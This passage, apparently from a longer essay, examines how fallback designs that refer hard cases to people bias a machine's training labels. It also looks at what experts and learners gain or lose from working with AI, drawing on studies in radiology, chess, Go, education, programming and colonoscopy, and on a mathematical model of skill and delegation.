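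The study covers one hospital and tools that are now old, and it cannot show whether the bad results came from the labels or from differences in scanners or patients. But uncertain labels are a problem for any tool. If a tenth of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect program will appear to be 90% accurate, and a program that has copied the labellers' mistakes may score higher. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons of AI with people typically ignore uncertainty in the experts' answers.

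### The cases that nobody labels

The fallback design adds a bias because people label only the cases that the machine refers. In the 1,000-case example, the machine is 98% sure about 700 cases and gets 14 of them wrong. If it refers the 200 middling cases every day, the hospital will have 73,000 new labels after a year, but none for the kind of case in which the machine makes those 14 errors. If the hospital filled the gap with the machine's own answers, retraining would treat those errors as correct.

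Referred cases are also unrepresentative of the rest. A program trained on the referred chest X-rays in Pesenti and colleagues' research as if they were typical would overestimate how often collapsed lungs occur by a factor of four or five.

A related problem is selective labels, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. Fifty have strong family support, which the record does not mention, and 10% of them would commit misconduct if released. The other 50 have no such support, and half of them would commit misconduct. A judge who notices the difference releases only the first 50, and five of them commit misconduct. A machine trained on these results will predict a 10% risk for anyone with this record. If it then releases all 100, the actual rate will be 30%, because the training data included only the lower-risk defendants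 the judge had selected.

Selective labels also make some mistakes permanent. A bank that lends to someone who cannot repay will find out and can correct its model, but it never finds out that someone it refused would have repaid. Retraining can therefore remove wrongful approvals while leaving wrongful refusals in place.

van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019), in *Hiring Algorithms*, describe a hiring system with this weakness. They spent seven months at a multinational they call MultiCo, where they observed 726 hours of work, including 110 meetings and 27 selection events. More than 10,000 people a year applied for about 100 trainee posts. To train the system, MultiCo asked 40 of its best employees to play games that measured their skills and traits, and the system scored applicants by how closely they matched. But managers' appraisals had determined who counted as one of the best,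 and everyone in the group had already been good enough for MultiCo to hire. The data could not show how well a rejected applicant would have done.

The comparison showed that human assessors tended to choose extraverts, even though the best employees were less extraverted than average. But once the system was in use, managers overruled its assessments and recruiters didn't always follow its fixed cut-off for rejecting candidates. The team that built the system blamed both groups for using it incorrectly.

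### Overrides and approvals as lessons

The managers' overrides could have been errors or evidence that the system was missing something, and the overrides alone are not enough to tell which. A radiologist who changes "normal" to "abnormal" may have seen a shadow that the program missed, may know that the patient has been coughing blood, may be more cautious than the program's designers, or may have clicked the wrong button. Only the correction for the missed shadow is straightforwardly useful for teaching the program to read images. If the program learns from the correction for the patient coughing blood, it will be trained to detect a difference that is not in the image, and may become less confident about healthy patients with similar images.

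In bail decisions, judges' overrides raised misconduct on average, so an algorithm that treated each override as a correction would probably have got worse. A short written reason would help to distinguish overrides based on new facts from those based on different priorities, and language models can now sort such notes in large numbers. But the person has to know the reason and be willing to record it.

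A person's private information can make learning harder for a machine even when the machine observes the outcome. In *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) study a machine that makes recommendations to a person who has information the machine lacks. The machine observes the person's decision and its outcome, but it cannot infer what they would have decided after a different recommendation. It may therefore have to try its possible rules one at a time, when it could otherwise have compared many at once.

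Learning can be measured by its total shortfall compared with the best rule. Suppose the machine must choose among 10,000 possible rules instead of 100. If it has all the person's information and knows how they use it, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall rises by about 40%. If the person has private information, the worst-case shortfall can rise tenfold. But learning can be much faster when the two sides can learn their parts separately.

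Approvals create the opposite problem, because they can make the machine's errors look like human judgements. The reviewer described earlier corrected 30 of a machine's 50 errors and spoiled 38 right answers. If the hospital retrains the machine on the approved records, the training data will include 20 of the machine's errors and 38 of the reviewer's, all approved by a radiologist. Automation bias makes this worse. If a reviewer approved everything, all 50 of the machine's errors would stay in the records, and the machine would appear to be 100% accurate when tested against them. *The Digital Apprentice* acknowledges a similar risk in its own design. Its agents are given more independence when people seldom correct them, but people may seldom correct an agent because they have stopped checking its work.

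### When the same people decide and teach

Mistakes can also circulate without automation bias. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies systems in which the people who decide referred cases also supply the training labels. A company with no earlier data might build a hiring system this way by asking its own staff to judge the first applicants.

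Suppose 80% of these reviewers always judge applicants from group B correctly but are right only half the time about group A. The other 20% have the opposite bias. If the system picks a reviewer at random, its decisions are right for 90% of group B but only 60% of group A. It then treats those decisions as correct and gives more weight to reviewers who agree with them and less to those who don't. A reviewer who judges group A correctly may lose influence for disagreeing with colleagues who are wrong. Keswani and colleagues prove that, in this simplified setting, repeated training never narrows the 30-point gap in accuracy.

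They propose using what the company already knows about its reviewers. The company can first send applicants to reviewers with relevant expertise or a background similar to the applicant's, so that the first labels are better, and the system then adjusts from there. This worked in their tests on two tasks, but it depends on the company's guesses about who will judge whom well. Asking more reviewers and taking a majority vote would not have helped, because most of them shared the same bias.

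### Auditing a random sample

The simplest remedy for unlabelled cases is to have people read some of them at random. If the hospital audits 1% of its 700 confident cases a day, a radiologist reads seven extra images a day and, at an error rate of 2%, will encounter about one error a week:

*700 × 1% × 2% × 7 days = 0.98 errors a week*

With only one error a week to learn from, the program will improve slowly, but the hospital can still measure its error rate over time. After 30 days and 210 audited cases, the margin of error on the 2% error rate will be nearly two percentage points either way. After a year and 2,555 cases, it will be about half a point. A hospital that wants to notice a sudden failure within days needs a larger sample or an additional warning signal.

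The audit sample has to be random. If radiologists choose which cleared images to check, they will pick the ones that look odd and miss errors in those that look ordinary. Random selection also lets engineers correct for the bias in referred cases. If each confident case has a one-in-100 chance of an audit, each audited case can count as 100 cases in retraining. Engineers cannot make this correction for cases that had no chance of being read.

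A less obvious problem with audits is that the auditor may be less accurate than the machine on these cases. In the example, the person gets only 92% of the confident cases right. Suppose each image is either normal or abnormal, and the person's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. In a week of 49 audits, the person will correctly disagree with the machine about once and wrongly disagree with it about four times. If the hospital treated every disagreement as a correction, it would teach the program about four mistakes for each one it fixed. It therefore needs a better check, such as a CT scan, whenever the two disagree, and it can probably afford this for about five cases a week.

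Random audits help less with selective labels. A second radiologist can reread an X-ray that the program cleared, but a second judge cannot find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A bank could lend to a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and accept the losses in exchange for the information. A court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random, but it can sometimes use differences that already exist, as the bail researchers did when they compared strict and lenient judges.

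### Changing the machine

Labels and corrections also do not change the system's design. If a program never receives the patient's earlier X-rays, thousands of corrected labels will not teach it to compare them. Somebody has to notice the problem and change what the program receives.

*Augmenting the algorithm* (Grønsund and Aanestad, 2020) describes a two-year case study of a company in international shipping that had introduced an algorithm to automate data analysis and prediction. The company created new roles and moved existing expertise into them, rather than simply replacing its analysts. People audited the algorithm by comparing its output with ground truth they had produced themselves. They also altered the algorithm and the way the company collected its data.

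Developers who try to do without experts can still end up relying on them. At one large international organisation, a team set out to build a hiring system that would learn from data alone, without hiring experts. Over two years, the developers repeatedly removed the experts' knowledge and brought it back, and eventually settled on a combination of machine learning and expertise. Working on the system made both the developers and the experts think harder about how they knew what they knew. *Artificial Intelligence at Work* (van den Broek, 2022), a three-year study of a hiring-AI vendor and its main client, likewise describes the technology as something that people keep renegotiating, not a finished product with predictable effects.

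These cases support a more demanding version of the fourth premise. Machines can learn a great deal from people, but people's decisions on referred cases are a poor way to teach them. The shipping company's analysts could find the algorithm's errors because they worked out their own answers and compared them with the algorithm's. An organisation can keep making that comparison only while it has people who can do the task without the machine.

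## What people learn from machines and what they forget

The shipping company's analysts could audit their algorithm because they could still do its work themselves. The fifth premise of the corrective argument is that people keep this ability. Under a fallback design, people may forget what they knew, because they get less practice and may do much of it with the machine's answer already on the screen. They may also learn from the machine, especially where it is now better than they are.

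### What to measure

A doctor's results with AI reveal little about what the same doctor could do without it. The right measure is unaided performance, which is how well a person does a task without the machine, including after a period of working with it. The test needs new cases, because people can remember the answers to old ones, and it should come after a delay, because some of what people pick up in practice fades within days. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, separates two quantities that are easy to confuse:

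*effect of past help = later unaided score after practising with AI − later unaided score after practising another way*

*cost of removing the tool = score with the tool now − score without it now*

Suppose two groups of trainee radiologists both start at 60% accuracy. One group practises with AI and then scores 90% with it and 70% without it. The other practises alone and then scores 78%. Removing the tool lowers the first group's accuracy by 20 points, but a large drop may only mean that the tool is good. Practising with AI rather than alone leaves the first group 8 points less accurate when it works without the tool. Neither group has become less skilled, since even the first is 10 points better without the tool than when it started.

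At least three things can go wrong, and each needs different evidence.

| What goes wrong | At the X-ray hospital | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling: people lose a skill they had | An experienced radiologist misses tumours they would once have found | Their unaided score falls by more than that of similar people who did not use AI |
| People never acquire the skill | A trainee who has always had AI cannot read an X-ray alone | Trainees who practised with AI do worse alone than trainees who practised without it |
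| People learn the machine's mistakes | A radiologist keeps misreading one kind of shadow after the program has gone | Their unaided errors match the program's errors |

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People have the best chance of learning from machines when the teaching is deliberate. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find chess ideas in AlphaZero that the best human players lacked, and to teach those players the ideas.

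AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. For any position, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues assumed that a chess idea corresponds to a list of weights, *v*, with one weight for each number. The strength of the idea in a position is then:

*score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₙzₙ*

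To find the weights, the researchers first picked out positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. These positions probably involve ideas that the program learned late in its training. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with weaker ones that its search had rejected. They then looked for weights that gave the preferred continuation a higher score at every step, or a lower score if the idea was something to avoid, using as few non-zero weights as possible. These weights may capture the reason for AlphaZero's plan.

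This produced many candidates, some of which applied to only one position or were already known. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each idea could be taught. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the idea. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. A student should learn more from examples of a real idea than from random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

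The next filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues collected the network's numbers for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and broke each collection down into basic patterns. They then tried to rebuild each idea from each set of patterns:

*novelty = error when rebuilding from human patterns − error when rebuilding from AlphaZero's patterns*

They kept an idea only if its novelty was positive for every number of patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates after both filters.

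The pupils were four of the world's best players, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each worked on three or four ideas. They first solved four puzzles for each idea, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved four new puzzles for each idea. Nobody explained the ideas in words. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
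|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before being taught AlphaZero's ideas and 24 of 52 afterwards. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, then retreated, because the pawn's new position would make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this idea solved none of the four puzzles before the teaching and two of the four after it. The teaching failed to convey another idea, giving up material for space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the teaching but missed it in a similar puzzle afterwards.

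The numbers are small, and the experiment had no control group. Grandmasters who had studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions might have improved as much by getting a feel for its style. The later puzzles may also have been easier, and an answer counted as right only if it matched AlphaZero's choice. Schut and colleagues did not test whether the players remembered the ideas months later. Still, the experiment suggests that experts can learn from a machine even when nobody has put the lesson into words, much as apprentices learn from a master.

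### Go and chess players

Go players have been learning from machines for longer and less formally. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, its 37th move in one game astonished the commentators. A 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to judge the quality of 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Players made significantly better decisions after such programs appeared. Novel moves also became more common and more likely to be good. Professionals compete without AI, so these are gains in unaided play, although players may have memorised some of the moves beforehand.

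Chess players gained from computers long before AlphaZero. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites research by Gaessler and Piezunka in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year. Most of the gain went to weaker players, while ratings at world-champion level stayed flat. A chess computer, Yao points out, replaces the opponent and leaves the player to do the thinking, whereas a chatbot can also do the thinking.

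### Better practice without better tests

A school experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) is the best-known evidence that chatbots can hinder learning. Some high-school classes practised maths with a standard chatbot, some with a version that gave hints, and some without AI. All then took an exam without AI. Yao reports that the standard chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, but its users did 17% worse in the exam than students who had practised without AI. The version that gave hints raised practice grades without that drop in exam results.

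The loss is less certain than it first appeared. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) repeated the analysis and got the same estimates, with much wider margins of error. The 2,848 results came from only 44 classrooms, and students in the same classroom share a teacher, so their results are not independent. Also, six of the 13 classes with the standard chatbot had teachers who taught no class in the other groups, which makes it hard to separate the chatbot's effect from the teacher's. After correcting for the small number of classrooms, the paper found that the effect on the exam could be anywhere from a loss of 12.4 points out of 100 to a gain of 1.5.

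The practice gains and the contrast between practice and exam both held up. The tutor raised practice scores by 36 points, but its effect on the exam was close to zero, with a plausible range that excludes gains above about 3 points. Students can therefore improve greatly while using AI and then do almost no better on an exam, even if the chatbot did no harm. The exam took place only minutes after the practice, so it cannot show lasting effects. A study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, cited by Trattner, estimated that homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell after students began using AI. The study covers a realistic period, but its estimates depend on assumptions about how scores would have changed without AI for students who took it up at different times.

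Professional programmers also learned less with AI in a randomised experiment. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers two tasks that required Trio, a programming library they had not used before. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. A person who supervises an AI programmer needs that skill most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

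Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so this is a case of not acquiring a skill. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and found six ways people used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Did some work themselves, then handed over more and more | 35% | 22 minutes |
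| Let it write the code | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Let it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 86% | 24 minutes |

The AI group had only 26 people, so each average covers just a handful, and people chose their own way of working. More curious programmers might have asked more questions and might also have learned more without AI. But the table does show that people can learn while letting the assistant write the code, provided they then work out what the code does. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them on their own.

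### When good results with AI predict poor results without it

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, October 2026) compared the same people's results with and without an assistant. In the main experiment, 111 people used a chatbot to help them play the end of a game of Othello, in which players capture each other's discs. The researchers secretly gave the chatbot the best move each time, which it would reveal to anyone who asked. The participants then played two similar positions alone. Another 100 people played all three positions without AI.

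Players who had the chatbot's help finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without it. In the later games, when nobody had help, the two groups did about equally well. Those who had used the chatbot averaged 0.25 more discs, with a plausible range of 0.6 fewer to 1.1 more.

Within the AI group, however, people who did better with the chatbot tended to do worse without it. Among the 97 who finished every game, the correlation between the two rankings was a modest −0.31, where −1 would mean they were exactly opposite. A hospital that chose its backup readers by their results with AI would be assuming that people who do better with AI also do better without it.

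The conversations suggest why. Players who often asked for the next move did better with the chatbot and worse without it, while those who often explained their own thinking did no better with it but did better later. One participant asked where to play, typed "now?" four times and won the assisted game after a 68-second conversation, then averaged only 24 discs alone. Another explained why a move looked safe, learned from the chatbot that a diagonal capture was possible, and averaged 36 discs alone. A third lost the assisted game badly and complained that the chatbot was unhelpful, but had asked about general principles and also averaged 36 discs later.

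People who explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages later averaged 1.8 more discs than the group without AI. No group, including the people who asked for the most answers, did significantly worse than the group without AI. Li and colleagues did not control how people used the chatbot, so attentive players may have been more likely both to explain their thinking and to remember what they learned. Players also judged their own learning poorly. After the unaided games, the AI group rated its success higher than the group without AI did, although it had done no better.

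*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) asked 124 adults to solve puzzles by putting six objects in order, and randomly varied how tempting AI help was. One group had no AI. The second could give up a few points to have the AI reveal the position of one object, and the third had to give up more points for the same help. When the help ended, all three groups were equally accurate, but the second group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI. People who had spent a larger share of their time working on each puzzle before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no clear difference. These results are consistent with AI doing harm by replacing practice, in which case someone who tries hard first can ask for help often without losing much.

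### Learning the machine's mistakes

People can also learn too much from a machine. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, studied how trainees pick up a machine's bias. As Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe the experiment, 86 medical students classified images by their mix of dark and light cells. For the first half, some students received suggestions from a simulated AI that was right about most images but consistently wrong about one difficult type, while the others worked alone. The suggestions then stopped.

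Afterwards, students who had used the AI still got 26% of the difficult type wrong, compared with 1% of those who had not. On new, evenly balanced images, they chose the answer that matched the AI's bias 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the other students. On the remaining images, they made slightly fewer errors than the other students (about 0% against 2%). They seem to have learned the AI's cut-off between the two categories, including the part that was wrong.

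Learning a program's mistakes is particularly harmful when the program refers cases to the person who has learned them. A radiologist who has lost some skill may still disagree with the program and catch some of its errors, but one who has learned its mistakes will make the same ones, so referring those cases gains nothing. Comparing the radiologist's answers with the program's would not reveal the problem, since the two would agree.

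Feedback on people's own answers may help them learn better rules. In another experiment that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed, Federico Cabitza and Lucía Vicente gave 289 medical students a simulated diagnostic task. In three groups with AI, 70 students received its advice, 94 received the advice and the AI's level of confidence in it, and 57 also found out after each case whether they and the AI had been right. All of them then worked alone. Some cases depended on a diagnostic sign that nobody had told them about.

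| Later accuracy without AI | Advice | Advice and confidence | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cases with the hidden sign | 48.0% | 46.2% | 55.8% |
| 40 cases with known signs | 78.3% | 80.1% | 74.2% |
| All 70 cases | 65.3% | 65.5% | 66.3% |

The feedback group did better on the hidden sign, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the correct answer in all 30 of those cases was "positive", so students who had only become more willing to answer "positive" would also have done better on them. Such students would probably have done worse on some of the other cases, as the feedback group did. The feedback group got about 2.3 more of the hidden-sign cases right than the advice group and about 1.6 fewer of the known ones, so the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly the same. The researchers also assigned students by month of birth rather than at random. The experiment shows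 that the form of help can affect what people do later, but it is weak evidence that feedback made them better diagnosticians.

### Longer use at work

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, but Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces does not record who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Some of these users also appeared on the entry lists of two elite competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person.

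Among users who were not on those lists, those with stronger signs of AI use after ChatGPT's release tended to progress more slowly. A difference of one standard deviation (roughly the gap between a typical user and one with stronger signs than five in six others) was associated with about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Yao found no significant link among users on the lists. Among those who took up the sport in the AI era and reached the university competition, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with higher team scores, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

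Yao thinks the competitions select people who use AI to support their practice and screen out those who use it to avoid practice. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Talented programmers also solve problems at the first attempt, and people can use AI in the Codeforces contests that determine the ratings. The study is more useful as a warning that two people may have the same record of solved problems even though only one could have solved them alone.

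Workplace experiments have also produced mixed results. In one that Yao describes, patent lawyers worked with or without AI for three months and then completed a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly. At a call centre whose AI assistant sometimes broke down, workers who had used it retained some of what they had learned from it, and still handled chats faster during the breakdowns than they had before it arrived.

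### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most widely cited evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. Some took place in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and the rest in the three months after, when doctors were using it for only some patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones.

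With about 700 procedures in each period, the margin of error on the drop of six percentage points is about 4.5 points either way, so chance alone is an unlikely cause. The harder problem is that other things may have changed. As Trattner notes, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from anything else that happened at the same time. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. A stronger study would include centres that had not introduced AI:

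*effect of AI = change at centres that introduced it − change at similar centres that did not*

If detection had fallen by four points at the other centres over the same months, AI could account for only two points of the Polish drop.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark suspicious areas, and kept waiting when it was off. They would miss adenomas in either case, so detection rates alone cannot be used to tell which happened. The remedy would differ, though, because a reminder might be enough to break the habit, while regaining a lost skill takes practice.

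A replication would settle more than further argument about the original data. In an October 2026 review with searches up to August, Sánchez still bases the claim on this one study and grades it as a "signal", a result that suggests a hypothesis and needs confirmation.

Even if the drop is real, patients might still be better off overall. Sánchez reports two trials in which AI raised adenoma detection, from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. If AI raises detection by nine points when it is on, and past use of it lowers detection by six points when it is off, a clinic's average detection rate rises as long as the AI is on for more than 40% of procedures. But a good average is not enough for a fallback design, where doctors work without AI when it has failed or cannot handle the case, because the entire loss falls on those patients.

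### What makes the difference

Trying first seems to protect learning. People who did so improved more in the logic puzzles, and those who explained their own moves got better results in Othello. The grandmasters also had to choose a move before they saw AlphaZero's. In the heart-sound experiment, doctors who answered first ended up less accurate when the AI failed, but this does not contradict the other findings. That experiment measured how well doctors handled the AI's suggestions, whereas learning depends on whether people do the work at all.

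After trying to answer, people need to find out what was wrong with their answer. The Othello player who had misunderstood diagonal captures could learn the rule only because the chatbot had access to the player's faulty reasoning. The evidence from the medical students is weaker, but it matches Kahneman and Klein's view that expertise needs practice with good feedback. The feedback has to come from the true outcome, because people who are corrected using the machine's answer will also learn its mistakes.

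An explanation teaches most when it gives people a rule they can use on the next case. In the logic puzzles, the AI revealed an object's position but not how to work it out, whereas the programmers who asked about concepts got something they could apply to the quiz. Trattner cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which contrastive explanations, which say why one option is better than another, improved people's independent decisions more than one-sided ones did. Correctness alone does not make an explanation useful. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 novice medical students AI explanations of diagnoses. Correct explanations did not significantly help the students, while misleading ones made them less accurate.

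People can also learn to ask AI for less help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 704 people who practised fractions. All except a control group had an AI assistant, which gave general guidance unless someone explicitly asked for an intermediate result or the full answer. Between exercises, some participants received metacognitive feedback, which helps people monitor their own thinking. It described how much help they had been requesting, explained what this meant for their learning and prompted them to reflect on whether they understood the method.

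The feedback roughly halved the odds that people asked for a full answer and raised their odds of success in a later test without AI by about 51%. For someone with a 50% chance of getting a question right, that would mean a rise to about 60%. Maier and colleagues also tried paying people for effort, with ten points for a correct answer without much help and one point if they had asked for the full answer, but found no evidence that this changed either result. Because the feedback was assigned at random, this is better evidence of its effect than the patterns people chose for themselves, at least for a short test of fractions.

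### From learners to experts

Most of the people in these experiments were learning something new, so the results apply more directly to trainee radiologists than to senior ones, who are already skilled. A hospital with excellent backup readers today may still fail the fifth premise in ten years because its trainees practised with an AI that did the difficult part for them.

Experts may learn more from AI than beginners do, because they can relate its answers to what they already know. The senior patent lawyers gained more reliably than the junior ones, and the grandmasters needed only a few examples of each idea. Experts can also be better at rejecting bad advice. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, wrong AI explanations lowered laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. But the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram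 experiment did far worse when the AI was wrong. Both results come from people who could see the AI's answer, so neither shows how well the experts would have done alone.

The greater danger for experts is losing skills they stop using, and an hour-long experiment cannot measure that. Trattner cites research by Casner and colleagues (2014) in which airline pilots got worse at flying skills they seldom practised, especially mental ones such as navigating and remembering procedures. Pilots need these skills when the automation fails. Judging a doubtful X-ray is also a mental skill, but it is unclear how quickly a radiologist would lose it.

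Whether radiologists keep their skills probably depends on which kind of fallback they work in. Under referral, they still read images without the machine's answer, so they keep practising, though on an unusual mix of cases with few normal chest images for comparison. Under approval, they may see thousands of images a year without ever making a decision before the program does. Their record will then look like steady practice but won't show how well they would do alone.

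## How to keep both people and machines learning

People's learning and the machine's learning affect each other. Suppose the radiologist who reads the 200 referred images a day in the 1,000-case example drops from 92% accuracy to 84% through lack of practice. The radiologist then makes 32 wrong decisions a day instead of 16. If the hospital retrains its program on those decisions, the program learns from twice as many wrong labels. It may then start to make more mistakes when the radiologist has become worse at catching them.

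### A model of skill and delegation

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe the human side of this problem with two equations. A person faces many similar tasks, does some of them alone and hands the rest to a machine. The model uses five symbols:

- θ (theta) is the person's skill, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible.
- *p* is the share of tasks the person delegates to the machine.
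- θₐ is the machine's skill on the same scale, which stays fixed.
- Δ (delta) is how strongly delegated tasks erode skill, relative to how strongly practised tasks build it.
- κ (kappa) is how quickly the person changes their habits of delegation.

The equations are:

*rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]*

*rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]*

In the first equation, the gain from practice, (1 − *p*)(1 − θ), is larger for people who do more tasks themselves and have more left to learn. The loss from disuse, Δ*p*θ, is larger for people who delegate more and have more skill to lose. In the second equation, (1 − θ)² measures how far the person's work falls short of perfect, and (1 − θₐ)² does the same for the machine. Delegation rises when the machine does better and falls when the person does better. The factors in front of the brackets keep skill and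 delegation between 0 and 1.

If the delegated share never changes, skill settles where the gain from practice equals the loss from disuse:

*long-run skill = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + Δp)*

When Δ is 2 and 30% of tasks are always delegated, the result is 0.7 ÷ 1.3, or 0.54. It is the same whether the person starts as a beginner or an expert.

| Share of tasks delegated | Long-run skill if Δ is 2 | Long-run skill if Δ is 0.1 |
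|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| 95% | 0.03 | 0.34 |

Huang and Vishnoi use 2 as an example, not a measurement. The last column shows how much the results depend on this value. A radiologist with twenty years' experience may forget slowly, and would then keep much of their skill even if they delegated heavily.

When delegation adapts to results, there are two stable outcomes. The person either has full skill and delegates nothing, or has lost the skill and delegates everything. There is also a saddle between these outcomes, a point where neither skill nor delegation changes, but where a small push usually sends the person towards one outcome or the other. At the saddle, the person's skill equals the machine's skill, θₐ, and the delegated share is (1 − θₐ) ÷ (1 − θₐ + Δθₐ). If θₐ is 0.5 and Δ is 2, the saddle is at skill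 0.5 and delegation 0.33. A boundary through the saddle separates the starting points that lead to high skill from those that lead to low skill.

Suppose two trainees start with a skill of 0.4, and κ is 3. One initially delegates 20% of tasks and the other 30%. At first both improve, and both delegate more because the machine is better than they are. The first trainee overtakes the machine when delegation has reached about 25% of tasks, then delegates steadily less and ends up with full skill. The second reaches a skill of about 0.43, then starts to decline without ever catching the machine, and eventually delegates everything.

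At first, the second trainee does better with the machine, with an average loss of 0.33 compared with 0.36 if they did all the work alone. In the long run, though, their average loss is 0.25 with the machine and almost zero without it. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the early advantage permanently disappears by the time the trainee would have matched the machine through practice alone. This comparison makes practice look better than it is, because everyone in the model who works alone for long enough becomes perfect.

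### Why a better machine can make the problem worse

A better machine stays ahead of the person for longer, so delegation has more time to grow before the person catches up. The boundary moves down, so more starting points lead to low skill. With a machine skill of 0.8, the saddle is at skill 0.8 and delegation 0.11. The trainee who delegated 20% of their tasks and reached full skill with the weaker machine now ends up with low skill. So does someone who starts out as good as the machine but delegates 20% of their tasks.

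With the better machine, a person's low skill also does less harm, because the loss when the machine does everything falls from 0.25 to 0.04. Low skill is acceptable if nobody will ever need to do the task by hand again, but it is a problem in a fallback design, which needs the person when the machine has failed.

Huang and Vishnoi consider a version of their model in which people who study the machine's output move towards its level of skill. If this effect is as strong as forgetting, the low outcome rises from zero to half the machine's skill, but their analysis still shows two separate outcomes.

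Huang and Vishnoi say their model describes possible patterns and is not calibrated to how people behave. They chose the equations partly because they could analyse them, and they checked several variations only by simulation. The model also leaves out work in which people review, repair or verify what the machine has done, which is much of what happens under approval. They explain how to test the model by giving people occasional tasks without AI and checking whether people on opposite sides of the estimated boundary diverge. However, they have tried the calculation only on synthetic data.

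Another weakness of the model, which matters for hospitals, is that skill depends on the share of tasks people do themselves rather than the number. In the model, the skill of a radiologist who reads 30 of 100 images changes in the same way as that of one who reads 300 of 1,000. If radiologists spend the time automation saves on other images, they may get as much practice as before, although on a different mix of images.

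### Rare hard cases and missing apprentices

In a fallback design, the hospital decides what share of cases to delegate to the machine. The single outcome in the table would apply if that share never changed, but hospitals will probably give the machine more cases as its results improve relative to the radiologists'. Learning to defer does this automatically, because it refers a case to a person only when the person is more likely than the machine to be right. A radiologist who gets worse therefore receives fewer cases and gets less practice. Mou and colleagues' method, which tracks a person's accuracy over time, comes close to implementing the second equation in software.

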